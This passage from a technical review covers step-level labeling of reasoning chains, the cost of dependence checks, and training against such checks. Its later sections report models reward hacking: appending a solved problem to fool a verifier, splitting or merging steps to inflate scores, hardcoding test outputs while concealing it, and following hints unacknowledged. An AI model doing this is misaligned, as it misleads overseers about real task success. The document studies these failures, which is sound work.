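Feng and colleagues also used the check to select training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on ProofWriter was 51.1% after training on chains that passed and 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains. On BioASQ, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. They attribute the gain to the larger share of correct answers among the selected chains. Training on chains selected only for correct answers would show whether checking the steps also helped.

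*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Its model adds a short record to each step, giving an identifier, the earlier steps or facts the step depends on, the rule it applies and its conclusion in formal language. A prover then checks whether each conclusion follows from its listed dependencies. In reinforcement learning, a right answer received the full reward of 1 if every step passed and 0.3 if any step failed.

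One study compared a stepwise reward with a reward for the final answer only. A large language model judged whether each solution was sound, meaning that both the answer and the reasoning were right. On hard logic problems, 22.0% of solutions were sound with the answer-only reward and 76.1% with the stepwise reward. The share of right answers was almost the same, at 91.3% and 93.0%, so most of the right answers from the model trained on answers alone relied on bad reasoning. The stepwise training also changed the format, so some of the improvement may come from writing in small, explicit steps.

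### Declared premises and actual ones

None of these formats guarantees that the model used the premises it lists. Ling and colleagues give an example in which it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculates 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cites only the statement about the difference, so it must have taken the 0.81 from somewhere else. The opposite mistake, citing a premise without using it, is harder to notice. A model can cite step 1 for the value 84 but recalculate 12 × 7 from the question, and the text would look exactly the same as if it had used step 1.

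A prover can check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but it can't detect whether the model used them to produce it. For example, a total of 129 follows from 84 and 45 wherever the model got those numbers. *VERICOT* also searches for premises that would justify the step, so it may find a justification the model didn't use. An LLM judge considered about a fifth of its common-sense premises unnecessary for the step they were meant to support.

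This is less of a problem for labeling, because if the prover confirms that a step follows from true premises, the step is right even if the model reached it by another route. False confirmation doesn't arise, since the verdict comes from the prover and not from a continuation. But the translation into formal statements must be accurate and cover all the reasoning. Feng and colleagues warn that their system can't guarantee that the original text or the added premises are correct. Chen and colleagues note that the formal statements may leave out part of the reasoning.

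Declarations are less useful as evidence that a rollout depended on a step. If step 3 cites step 1, the citation doesn't show whether an error in step 1 would have changed the answer. A Monte Carlo labeler could test for that dependence with a value edit.

### Comparing the gains

Several of these studies report ProcessBench scores, so it is tempting to rank the methods. The table shows why this would be misleading:

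| Training data | Starting model | Solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| The same, after consensus filtering | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | about 344,000 | about 46.5 |
| Human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128,000 | 30.4 |
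| The same, after discounting open repairs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| Planted errors (Chi and Wang) | Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 19.2 |

The two verifiers trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels differ by almost 10 points, which is more than consensus filtering gained. Discounting open repairs gained more than consensus filtering did, but it started from a much lower score and ended slightly lower. Only differences within a study are good evidence of how well a method works.

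No published study appears to have compared string matching, value edits and ablation as filters on the same step labels. None seems to have used even one of these checks to filter Monte Carlo labels and then trained a verifier on the result. Yu and colleagues replaced steps to find out which were necessary, but they used the resulting scores to shorten training examples for models that solve problems.

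*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests eleven methods of detecting unfaithful chains of thought, including planting mistakes, removing steps, asking for an early answer and using LLM judges. But it scores them on whether they detect that a chain doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A chain's faithfulness doesn't determine whether its steps are correct, so the best detector in the benchmark may not be the best filter for step labels.

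The trial suggested earlier for string matching could cover all three filters if researchers applied each one to the same set of rollouts. It would also need a judge that sees the step without the rollout, to show whether seeing the continuation helps, and a filter that discards the same number of rollouts at random. The researchers would then train the same starting model on each set of labels. The most informative result would be how many errors each verifier finds in solutions with correct answers, because false confirmation does the most damage there.

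## What do the checks cost, and in what order should they run?

Every check except string matching needs a language model to read or write more text. Writing costs more than reading, so a rough cost estimate can count only the tokens the model writes. For example, a chain of 20 steps with 100 tokens each has 2,000 tokens. A rollout writes the remaining steps and perhaps 50 tokens of final answer, which averages 1,000 tokens over the 20 starting points.

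| Check | Calculation | Tokens written per chain |
|---|---|---|
| String matching on existing rollouts | Parser only | 0 |
| Rewriting the later step in each of the 190 pairs | 190 × 100 | 19,000 |
| Monte Carlo labels, eight rollouts per step | 8 × 20 × 1,000 | 160,000 |
| One value edit per step, eight continuations | 8 × 20 × 1,000 | 160,000 |
| One hundred resamples per step | 100 × 20 × 1,100 | 2.2 million |

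The value edits need continuations of the unedited step as a baseline, but the Monte Carlo rollouts already supply these. Resampling takes slightly more compute per continuation because the model also rewrites the step.

The pairwise check also involves a lot of reading. To rewrite step 10 after an edit to step 3, the model must read the nine steps before step 10. Over all 190 pairs, this adds up to 247,000 tokens. A server that stores its work on shared text can read each edited chain once, which reduces the total to 19,000 tokens. Models also read much faster than they write, because they can process a whole passage in parallel.

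Running *K* rollouts from each of *n* steps in a chain of *L* tokens generates about *KnL*/2 tokens, so the total rises quickly as reasoning gets longer. *Beyond the First Error* reports that its solutions averaged 2,339 tokens and 6.9 steps on GSM8K, and 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps on the AIME 2024 competition problems. At these averages, eight rollouts per step would take about 65,000 tokens for a GSM8K solution and 1.3 million for an AIME solution.

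### What researchers have spent

Three studies report how much computing their Monte Carlo labels took:

| Study | Rollouts | Computing time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the First Error* | 8 per step, one 7-billion-parameter completer | 23,040 A100 GPU-hours for nearly 1 million steps | 83 GPU-seconds per step |
| Sun and colleagues | At least 16 per tested step, two completers of 7 and 8 billion parameters | 1,040 A100 GPU-hours for 50,000 steps | 75 GPU-seconds per step |
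| *SCAN* | 8 per step, only for solutions with wrong answers, 1.5-billion-parameter completer | 174 GPU-hours for 101,000 solutions | 6 GPU-seconds per solution |

The second row comes from Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They used much shorter solutions than those in the first row, but sampled more rollouts for each step they tested.

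The first row gives a rough conversion from tokens to time. If the solutions were as long as the same model's solutions to MATH problems, eight rollouts used about 21,500 tokens per step, generated at 260 tokens per GPU-second. At that speed, Monte Carlo labels for the 20-step chain would take about 10 minutes on one A100, and 100 resamples per step would take well over two hours.

*Beyond the First Error* also had an LLM judge label the same solutions. It doesn't report what the judge cost, but a judge that generates 4,000 tokens about a 20-step chain uses one-fortieth as many tokens as the rollouts do. The saving disappears if the judge is a large model that costs 40 times as much per token.

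The verifier trained on the judge's labels was somewhat better at choosing solutions. Given 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it chose one with the right answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels. The gap was wider with solutions from a Llama model, at 51.8% to 43.6%. These tests scored only final answers, so they don't show which verifier found more errors.

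The quality of the labels depends heavily on the judge. Human annotators accepted 96.3% of the step labels from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. They saw the judge's explanation while deciding, which may have made them lenient, though they also rejected correct labels when the explanations were bad. With Monte Carlo labels, two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and agreed less on longer solutions. One of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 10.5%.

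A model that only lists dependencies can be much smaller. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter annotator on one H100 GPU handled about 627 short requests a minute, or 61 to 109 with 7,000-token prompts. At those rates, asking for the premises of each of 20 steps would take 2 to 20 seconds, and asking about all 190 pairs of steps would take 18 seconds to 3 minutes.

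### Fewer steps and fewer rollouts

A labeler that needs only the first wrong step doesn't have to test every step. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of finding it in the same 800 flawed solutions:

| Search | Steps tested | Rollouts | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

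Binary search tests the middle step and then continues in the earlier or later half. The adaptive version starts earlier in the solution on hard problems and later on easy ones, but changing the starting point hardly reduced the number of steps tested. Most of the adaptive version's extra saving came from stopping once a completer had produced enough right answers.

Binary search is more vulnerable to false confirmation, because when a wrong step passes, the search also treats every earlier step as correct. Suppose the first error is in step 6 of 20. Testing the steps in order takes six tests, and only the last has to detect the error. Binary search tests steps 10, 5, 7 and 6, and three of these have to detect it. If each of those tests misses the error 30% of the time, independently, testing in order finds the right step 70% of the time and binary search only 34%. The real difference is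 probably smaller, since completers recover less often once errors have accumulated.

Sun and colleagues reduce such misses by crediting a step only if the completers' success rate from that step is more than about half their success rate from the question alone. On a problem that they solve nine times in ten, a wrong step that they repair three times in ten would fail. A right step with that same success rate would pass on a problem that they solve only three times in ten. The rule doesn't help if the completers repair nearly every error.

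The number of rollouts can also vary with the results. The labeler in *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used about 7 rollouts for steps with success rates below 20% or above 80%, and 20 for steps between 40% and 60%. Earlier methods used 16 for every step. If four-fifths of the steps need 7 rollouts and the rest need 20, the average is about 9.6. But this only makes measuring the success rate more efficient. A wrong step that the completer nearly always repairs still has a high success rate, so it gets few rollouts and is confidently labeled correct.

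*SCAN* saves even more, partly by skipping solutions with right answers, and reports needing only 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labeling. The verifier trained on its 101,000 solutions had an average ProcessBench F1 of 56.8, about the same as the one trained on human labels (56.5). But on Omni-MATH it found more errors (41.6% against 29.8%) and passed fewer of the correct solutions (52.7% against 86.3%).

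The labeler could also save tokens by stopping its tests once the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that models often settle in a single step, and that stopping there shortened chains by up to 55%. Skipping the last 55% of the steps would save only about 30% of the rollout tokens, because rollouts from late steps are short. The labeler would still need another way to judge the skipped steps.

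### Substitutes that write little or no text

The least compute-intensive way to measure an edit's effect is to read the answer's probability from the model instead of generating a continuation. Zhao and colleagues used a version that cuts the chain right after the edited step and asks for the answer. For the 20-step chain, the model would process only about 2,000 new tokens.

Early in a chain, however, the model may not be able to answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 14% after two steps and 27% after three, and reached 56% only with the complete chain. If the model can't work out the answer after step 1, changing 84 to 94 in that step may barely affect the answer's probability, even if the model would have used the 94 later.

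The researcher can instead keep the later steps and read the probability at the end. But the same study found that a model given a finished chain tends to copy the stated answer without retracing the reasoning, so this version can also miss the dependence unless the researcher removes or changes every later result.

Replacing the model's hidden states also avoids regenerating the reasoning, and *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* compares this method with text edits on the same items. Text edits changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of 873 cases, and replacing hidden states did so 11.4 points less often. Only the text edit worked on 111 items, and only the replacement worked on 14, so the two methods agreed on about 85% of items. Unrelated tests with the same success rates would still agree on about 70%. The tasks were chains of lookups, where dependence between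 steps is unusually clear.

Gradients can estimate the influence of every token in one pass, by measuring how much a tiny change in its internal representation would affect the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models that had followed a hint in the prompt. One admitted this in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The gradient measures correctly ranked the first model as relying more on its chain of thought, while a measure based on hiding the chain reversed the order. But with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time. The comparison also covers whole chains, so it doesn't show whether gradients identify the right steps, and the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of replacing 84 with 94.

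A more elaborate substitute changes the model itself. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, train the model briefly to make it less likely to write a given step $s_n$. They give the original and the altered model only the text before that step, $h_n$, and compare how confident each is in the answer $a_n$ that the original model gives at that point:

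$$c_n = \big|\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h_n)\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The step is important if suppressing it changes this confidence a lot.

This method generates almost no text but can still take a lot of computation. Each step needs five training updates, and each update processes the step, everything before it and another complete solution. For the 20-step chain, that is about 300,000 training tokens. Li and colleagues avoid most of this computation by scoring 1,000 solutions and training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which steps score highly. They still list the computation needed for the initial scoring as a limitation.

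In one test of the scores, deleting the lowest-scoring steps preserved accuracy better than choosing steps with two other scores that take less compute. In another, suppressing high-scoring steps changed more answers than suppressing low-scoring ones. Neither test compares the scores with value edits or resampling. The scores also measure something different from those two methods. In the pens example, the score for step 1 would compare answers given from the question alone, so it can't show whether the model later uses the written 84.

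Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that reading the text is not a reliable substitute either. They ran 50 rollouts per step, which comes to about 1 million tokens for the 20-step chain, and called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. In one chain, two remarks both began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

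Du and colleagues then asked language models to rank the steps using only the text. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which a random ranking gets about 0.02. Because the rollouts are noisy, even a perfect ranking would get only about 0.6. The best judge not trained for the task scored a ninth of that. Trained models reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on those with right answers, where false confirmation does the most damage. As with Levy and colleagues' readers, though, these scores don't measure how well a model can recognize which numbers a calculation uses.

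### A staged procedure

Since the costs differ so much, it makes sense to run the cheap checks first and send only unsettled steps to the next stage. The following procedure is a calculation with invented rates, not a tested recipe. It starts from steps that Monte Carlo labeling has credited:

1. Run the string check on the successful rollouts. If the step's value reappears as an operand and the arithmetic is right, keep the credit. Otherwise, pass the step on.
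2. Edit the value and sample eight continuations. Keep the credit if nearly all of them use the new value or openly reject it, and withdraw it if nearly all silently return to the old one. Pass on mixed results.
3. Resample the remaining steps 100 times and compare how often the different versions lead to the right answer.

If string matching settles a share *a* of the 20 steps and the edits settle a share *b* of the rest, the expected number of tokens is

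$$20\,(1-a)\,\big[\,8{,}000 + (1-b)\times 110{,}000\,\big]$$

| Type of problem | Settled by strings | Settled by edits | Steps edited / resampled | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly arithmetic | 80% | 75% | 4 / 1 | 142,000 |
| Mixed | 60% | 75% | 8 / 2 | 284,000 |
| Few numbers | 20% | 50% | 16 / 8 | 1,008,000 |

Running edits and resampling on every step would take 2.36 million tokens. The mixed case uses 88% fewer, but that is still almost twice as many as the original rollouts used, and two steps account for more than three-quarters of its tokens.

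Resampling takes fewer tokens if the labeler doesn't finish every continuation. *Thought Anchors* notes that many rewritten steps repeat the original, so the labeler can have the model rewrite only the step 100 times, using 10,000 tokens, and then continue from perhaps ten versions with a different value, using another 10,000. This lowers the total in the mixed case from 284,000 tokens to 104,000. Stopping the continuation of each value edit after the next calculation that should use the value would lower the total further, to about 46,000, but would miss any later repair.

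These savings may not apply to steps without numbers. Macar and colleagues found that a removed idea often returns, which means another round of resampling.

The early stages also limit how many false confirmations the procedure can detect. Suppose Monte Carlo labeling has credited 100 wrong steps, and the string check mistakenly accepts 20 of them. Of the remaining 80, the edits mistakenly accept 8, withdraw the credit from 52 and leave 20 unsettled. If resampling then catches 15 of those 20, the procedure catches 67 of the 100 wrong steps in total.

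Perfect resampling would raise the total from 67 to 72. Making the edits perfect as well would raise it only to 80, because the other 20 never reach those stages. Halving the string check's mistakes would raise the total to about 75, more than perfect resampling would. A labeler should therefore let the string check accept only clear cases, and send a random sample of these to the value edit anyway. Testing 5% of the 12 steps accepted in the mixed case would add about 5,000 tokens per chain and show how often the string check is wrong.

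### Costs that tokens leave out

Filtering also discards data that the labeler has already spent tokens on. Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter kept about 40% of the solutions, so at 160,000 tokens per solution, each one kept would take 400,000 tokens. A dependence check could discard far more on easy problems where, as Jia and Mu found, a model may recover from nearly every planted error. On those problems, the value edit would remove credit from most correct steps, and the labeler would need a judge or a calculator to label them again.

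The remaining data may also overrepresent mathematics that is easy to parse. If half the steps are arithmetic and half are verbal arguments, and the stages that need little compute settle 80% of the arithmetic steps and 20% of the verbal ones, a labeler that stops after those stages gets a dataset with four arithmetic steps for every verbal one. That dataset would give a verifier few training examples of missing cases or misapplied theorems. The rollout methods also need problems with known answers, which excludes most proofs and open-ended questions.

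Finally, a judge, which at scale will usually be an LLM, has to decide whether a continuation openly rejected a value or merely replaced it. Even small error rates add up over a long chain. If a judge is right about each step 96.3% of the time, as the annotators found for o1, and its errors are independent, it will label every step correctly in 47% of 20-step chains. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.6%, the figure falls to about one chain in 600.

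## What happens when models are trained against a dependence check?

So far, the labeler has used each check to filter labels on text from a fixed model, so the text doesn't change in response to the check's mistakes. A developer can also use the check's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well. Suppose that a check wrongly passes 5% of the continuations that ignored a step. Filtering lets those 5% through, and rewarding them can also increase their share as training goes on. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a rising average reward with falling performance on the intended task as the typical sign of such reward hacking.

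Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered text falls between these two uses. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (*LIFT*, 2025) replaced one step of a chain with an irrelevant fact, had the model continue, and measured how far the log-probability of its original answer fell. They kept continuations where it fell by between 0.5 and 8, making the original answer between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less likely. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on these continuations.

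Continuations that scored below 0.5 had typically ignored the inserted fact or openly corrected it. The filter discards both kinds, so the model learns from cases where a false step misled it. Swaroop and colleagues also trained the models on the right answers to protect accuracy. With that part of the training, Qwen3-8B solved 86.7% of the GSM8K problems and had an average dependence score of 1.33. Without it, the score rose to 3.14 and accuracy fell to 39.2%.

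### How pressure reaches a filter

When a dependence check is used to filter step labels, its mistakes can still indirectly reach the model that writes the reasoning. The labels train only a verifier, but developers also use verifiers as rewards. Suppose a string check credits wrong steps mainly when their values are small round numbers, which often reappear by chance. A verifier trained on these labels may learn to accept such steps, and a model trained against the verifier may then write more of them, even though nobody ran the string check during reinforcement learning.

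In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a similar pipeline with a different filter. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and labeled each step by majority vote. They trained a verifier on these labels, with a written explanation for each verdict, and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter math model. The model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers.

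Using agreement directly as the reward failed. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the math model for giving the most common answer among 16 of its own solutions, it learned within about 150 training steps to give identical wrong answers. This doesn't cleanly compare a filter with a reward, because the model being trained determined the vote on answers but had no influence on the vote that produced the labels.

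Even so, the math model exploited the verifier. Without strict rules on format, it ended its solution with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The verifier graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. In another version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the verifier marked correct, and the model split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into 39 raises it to 97.5%. A third version divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and the model put its entire solution into a single step.

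### Rewarding truncation and sufficiency scores

Ordinary training doesn't reliably make a model depend on its reasoning, which is why researchers have tried to reward dependence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of a chain. Their truncation score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), builds on the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer when it sees only the first $k$ of the chain's $T$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability when it sees all of them. Then

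$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, each distribution has only two outcomes, that answer or any other. The score is zero if the model was as sure of its answer at the start of the chain as at the end.

The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get an answer from the chain alone. A separate language model reads the chain $t'$, with any statement of the answer removed, once with the question $q$ and once without it. If $\hat{y}$ is the reader's answer, then

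$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\big]$$

The score is therefore 1 if the two answers match, even if both are wrong, and 0 if they differ.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, rewarding only right answers. The truncation score fell on 19 of the 40 and the sufficiency score on 17, probably because the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning. Training with reasoning beat training to answer directly by about 18 percentage points on tasks where at least one score ended high, but the two did about equally well where both scores ended low. In an extreme case, a Llama model's chain of thought for one type of logic puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its prompt.

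They then added one score at a time to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

Each addition raised its own score and generally the other one too. Final accuracy stayed about the same. In three further runs with the truncation reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended at a similar level.

A model could copy the question into its chain to raise its sufficiency score without reasoning better, since the reader would then not need to see the question separately. To test for this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gains remained. The chains also contained more concrete steps and calculations, according to another language model.

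They raised both scores without rewarding either. On eight tasks where the scores had been close to zero, they trained the model on 64 worked solutions by a stronger model, then rewarded only right answers. The truncation score reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the worked solutions, and the sufficiency score reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1.

### When dependence rewards make the reasoning worse

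Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got much worse results from a truncation reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a number-grid game, then tested it on five kinds of puzzle it had not trained on. They rewarded every version for right answers, and most versions also received a dependence score when the answer was right. The last column shows how often the chain acknowledged a misleading hint that had changed the model's answer.

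| Added reward | Average tokens | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes when the chain is cut short | 350 | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Truncation score (CIR) | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes after an inserted mistake | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Scrambled steps | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The two truncation rewards made the chains shorter and less informative. A language model judged 41% and 31% of their steps informative, compared with 52% for the model rewarded only for right answers. Fewer than a third of the chains explicitly derived the final answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information. If the chain doesn't determine the answer, the model has to guess, and it will probably guess differently when someone cuts the chain short, so a lucky right guess earns a high dependence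 reward.

The formula also rewards a model for dropping its checks. Suppose a chain works out the answer in its first half and checks it in its second, and the probability of the answer is 10% until the calculation is complete and 90% afterwards. Cutting this chain at ten evenly spaced points gives a truncation score of 0.27 bits. If the model drops the checks, so that the chain ends with the calculation, the score nearly doubles to 0.53 bits, whether or not the checks could have found an error.

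The error-insertion reward creates a different problem because it doesn't reward a model for correcting mistakes. Another model plants a mistake in the chain, and the model being trained continues from there and gets a higher reward if its answer changes. If the planted mistake changes 84 to 94 in the pens example, a model that writes "84, not 94" and reaches 99 gets no dependence reward. Training with this reward lowered the share of chains that contained self-correction from 18% to 12%. In a game that requires combining numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

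The fall in self-correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yu, Chen and colleagues counted chains that contained words such as "wait" or "actually", and a chain can contain these words without the model testing anything. The chains were also 60% shorter, so they had less room for such words. Shorter chains explain the fall in exploration less easily, because exploration was measured as a share of steps.

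### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used the same truncation score with the same weight, and their results on familiar tasks are similar. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on the two training tasks was 32.5% with the truncation reward and 34.5% without it. The large loss appeared only on new puzzles, which Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did not use to test their rewards. It did not appear when the model trained on the number-grid game alone; accuracy on new puzzles was then higher with the truncation reward (43.4%) than without it (39.2%).

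The length of the original chains may also affect whether training lengthens or shortens them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and ordinary training had left many chains with almost no content, so writing more was probably the easiest way to raise the score. The Gemma model could write up to 4,096 tokens and already wrote long chains, so it could raise its score by shortening them. The studies also used different base models, and only Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues gave the dependence reward to wrong answers as well as right ones. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

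### Scrambling the order of the steps

As a remedy, Yu, Chen and colleagues propose keeping every step and changing only the order. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the chain $s$, and let $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ be scrambled versions of the chain. The score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\tilde{s}^{(j)}\big)$$

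They treat each line as a step and use two scrambled versions. To make sure that the order changes enough, they use Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{t(t-1)/2}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the number of pairs still in their original order and $D$ the number now reversed. They look for orders with $\tau$ of at most 0.3. In the four-step pens solution, this means reversing at least three of the six pairs, for example by moving 129 − 30 = 99 to the front. If that lowered the probability of 99 from 99% to 70%, the score for this order would be ln(0.99/0.70), or about 0.35.

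A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning calculates the probabilities, so the model being trained can raise its score only by changing what it writes, not by becoming worse at answering from scrambled text. Yu, Chen and colleagues then rank the correct solutions to each question by score and add between −0.3 and 0.3 to each solution's reward, depending on its rank. Using the raw scores instead led to lower accuracy than using no dependence reward.

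This scrambling reward kept chains long and also gave the highest accuracy on new puzzles, 46.8%. The best of the other dependence rewards, the sufficiency score, reached 43.8%. When answers counted only if a language model also judged the reasoning correct, the scrambling reward averaged 43.4% across several numbers of attempts per problem, compared with 41.4% for the outcome reward alone. But its accuracy lead over the outcome reward shrank in a larger test, from 5.0 points with 100 questions per puzzle type to 1.3 points with 500 (44.9% against 43.6%).

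The score can miss dependence on steps whose order doesn't matter. A solution that tests four candidate answers separately can do so in any order, so scrambling the tests hardly matters even if the conclusion relies on all of them. The same is true of 12 × 7 = 84 and 5 × 9 = 45 in the pens example. The score may also depend partly on where the answer appears, since a model given a finished chain tends to copy the last answer in it.

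Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the chain, to show that their scrambling score is less sensitive to such cues than the error-insertion score. The scrambling score varied less in absolute terms, from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for the error-insertion score. But the two scores have different scales, and relative to its lowest value, the scrambling score varied more, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5.

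A model could also exploit the scrambling reward by writing "add 45 to this" instead of "84 + 45 = 129". "Add 45 to this" makes no sense out of order, so it would probably score higher, though it is harder to read and check. Yu, Chen and colleagues don't report looking for this.

Yu, Chen and colleagues report two harmful side effects. Across four types of hint, the model trained with the scrambling reward had a sycophancy rate of 21.8%, compared with 13.9% for the outcome reward alone. It also declined fewer questions on three tests of when a model should refuse to answer, with rates falling from 68.7% to 64.9%, from 7.6% to 4.0% and from 50.7% to 47.1%. They suggest that a model that relies more on its chain is also more easily swayed by the chain's contents.

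Because sycophancy rose, the model probably followed more hints without acknowledging them, even though it acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed. If the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model followed a hint, it followed one without acknowledging it on roughly 14% of questions (0.218 × 0.66), compared with about 11% for the outcome reward.

### Depending on the presence of reasoning

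A model can need some text in the space for reasoning without using what the text says. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They trained it with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full chain differs from the decision after a truncated one, and 0 otherwise. A right decision that depended on the rest of the chain therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1.

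Such a change in the decision may not result from losing the content of the reasoning. The untrained model spoke up in almost every case when it had no reasoning, so disrupting the chain could push it toward speaking regardless of the chain's content. Mendi and Bent tested this by comparing two interventions. Cutting the chain in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, measures how much the first half of the reasoning helped preserve the original decision. It is much smaller than the 27.7% that would have been counted as dependence in a simple truncation test.

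The reward produced no clear improvement in this controlled measure. Across three training runs, the differences were 6.3, 8.0 and 11.0 points, all below the untrained model's 12.6. With a reward for right decisions only, they were −7.0, 4.6 and 11.0 points. The runs varied so much that comparing a single run with each reward could have made either reward look better. The quality of the decisions didn't clearly improve either.

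Mendi and Bent suggest that the model can earn the bonus by learning to depend on the presence of a reasoning span rather than its content. They don't show directly that this happened, but the filler results show that the reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of dependence.

A labeler can use a similar control. To control for deleting step 1 from the pens solution, it can replace the step with irrelevant text of the same length. To control for a value edit, it can change a number that the answer doesn't need. Only an effect larger than the control's is evidence that the model used the content.

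### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid rewarding a dependence score. The model writes its solutions and receives its rewards as usual, but they change how training updates the model afterwards. The aim is to make the answer depend on the chain of thought and not directly on the question. Two of their methods act on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens:

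| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't attend to the question |
| Gradient mask | They can, but training doesn't directly strengthen that connection |
| CoT gradient | Only tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the changes in the model's parameters |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so the model learns to rely on it less |

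In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four methods made the model mention the hint more often, and the CoT gradient also clearly improved its accuracy when the hint was wrong.

In another task, the model had to repair code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. With every method, it learned to pass nearly all of these tests by writing the expected outputs into its code, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, its reasoning almost never revealed this trick. With the other three methods, its reasoning revealed the trick much more often, but the model still used it.

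Jia and colleagues also trained a math model without any hints and added wrong hints only in the test. Training with the CoT gradient didn't reduce how often the model followed them, but the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it. Under ordinary training, such mentions became rarer over time. Accuracy without hints was about the same for both training methods. The two attention masks needed too much compute for this experiment, because the amount grows with the square of the text's length.

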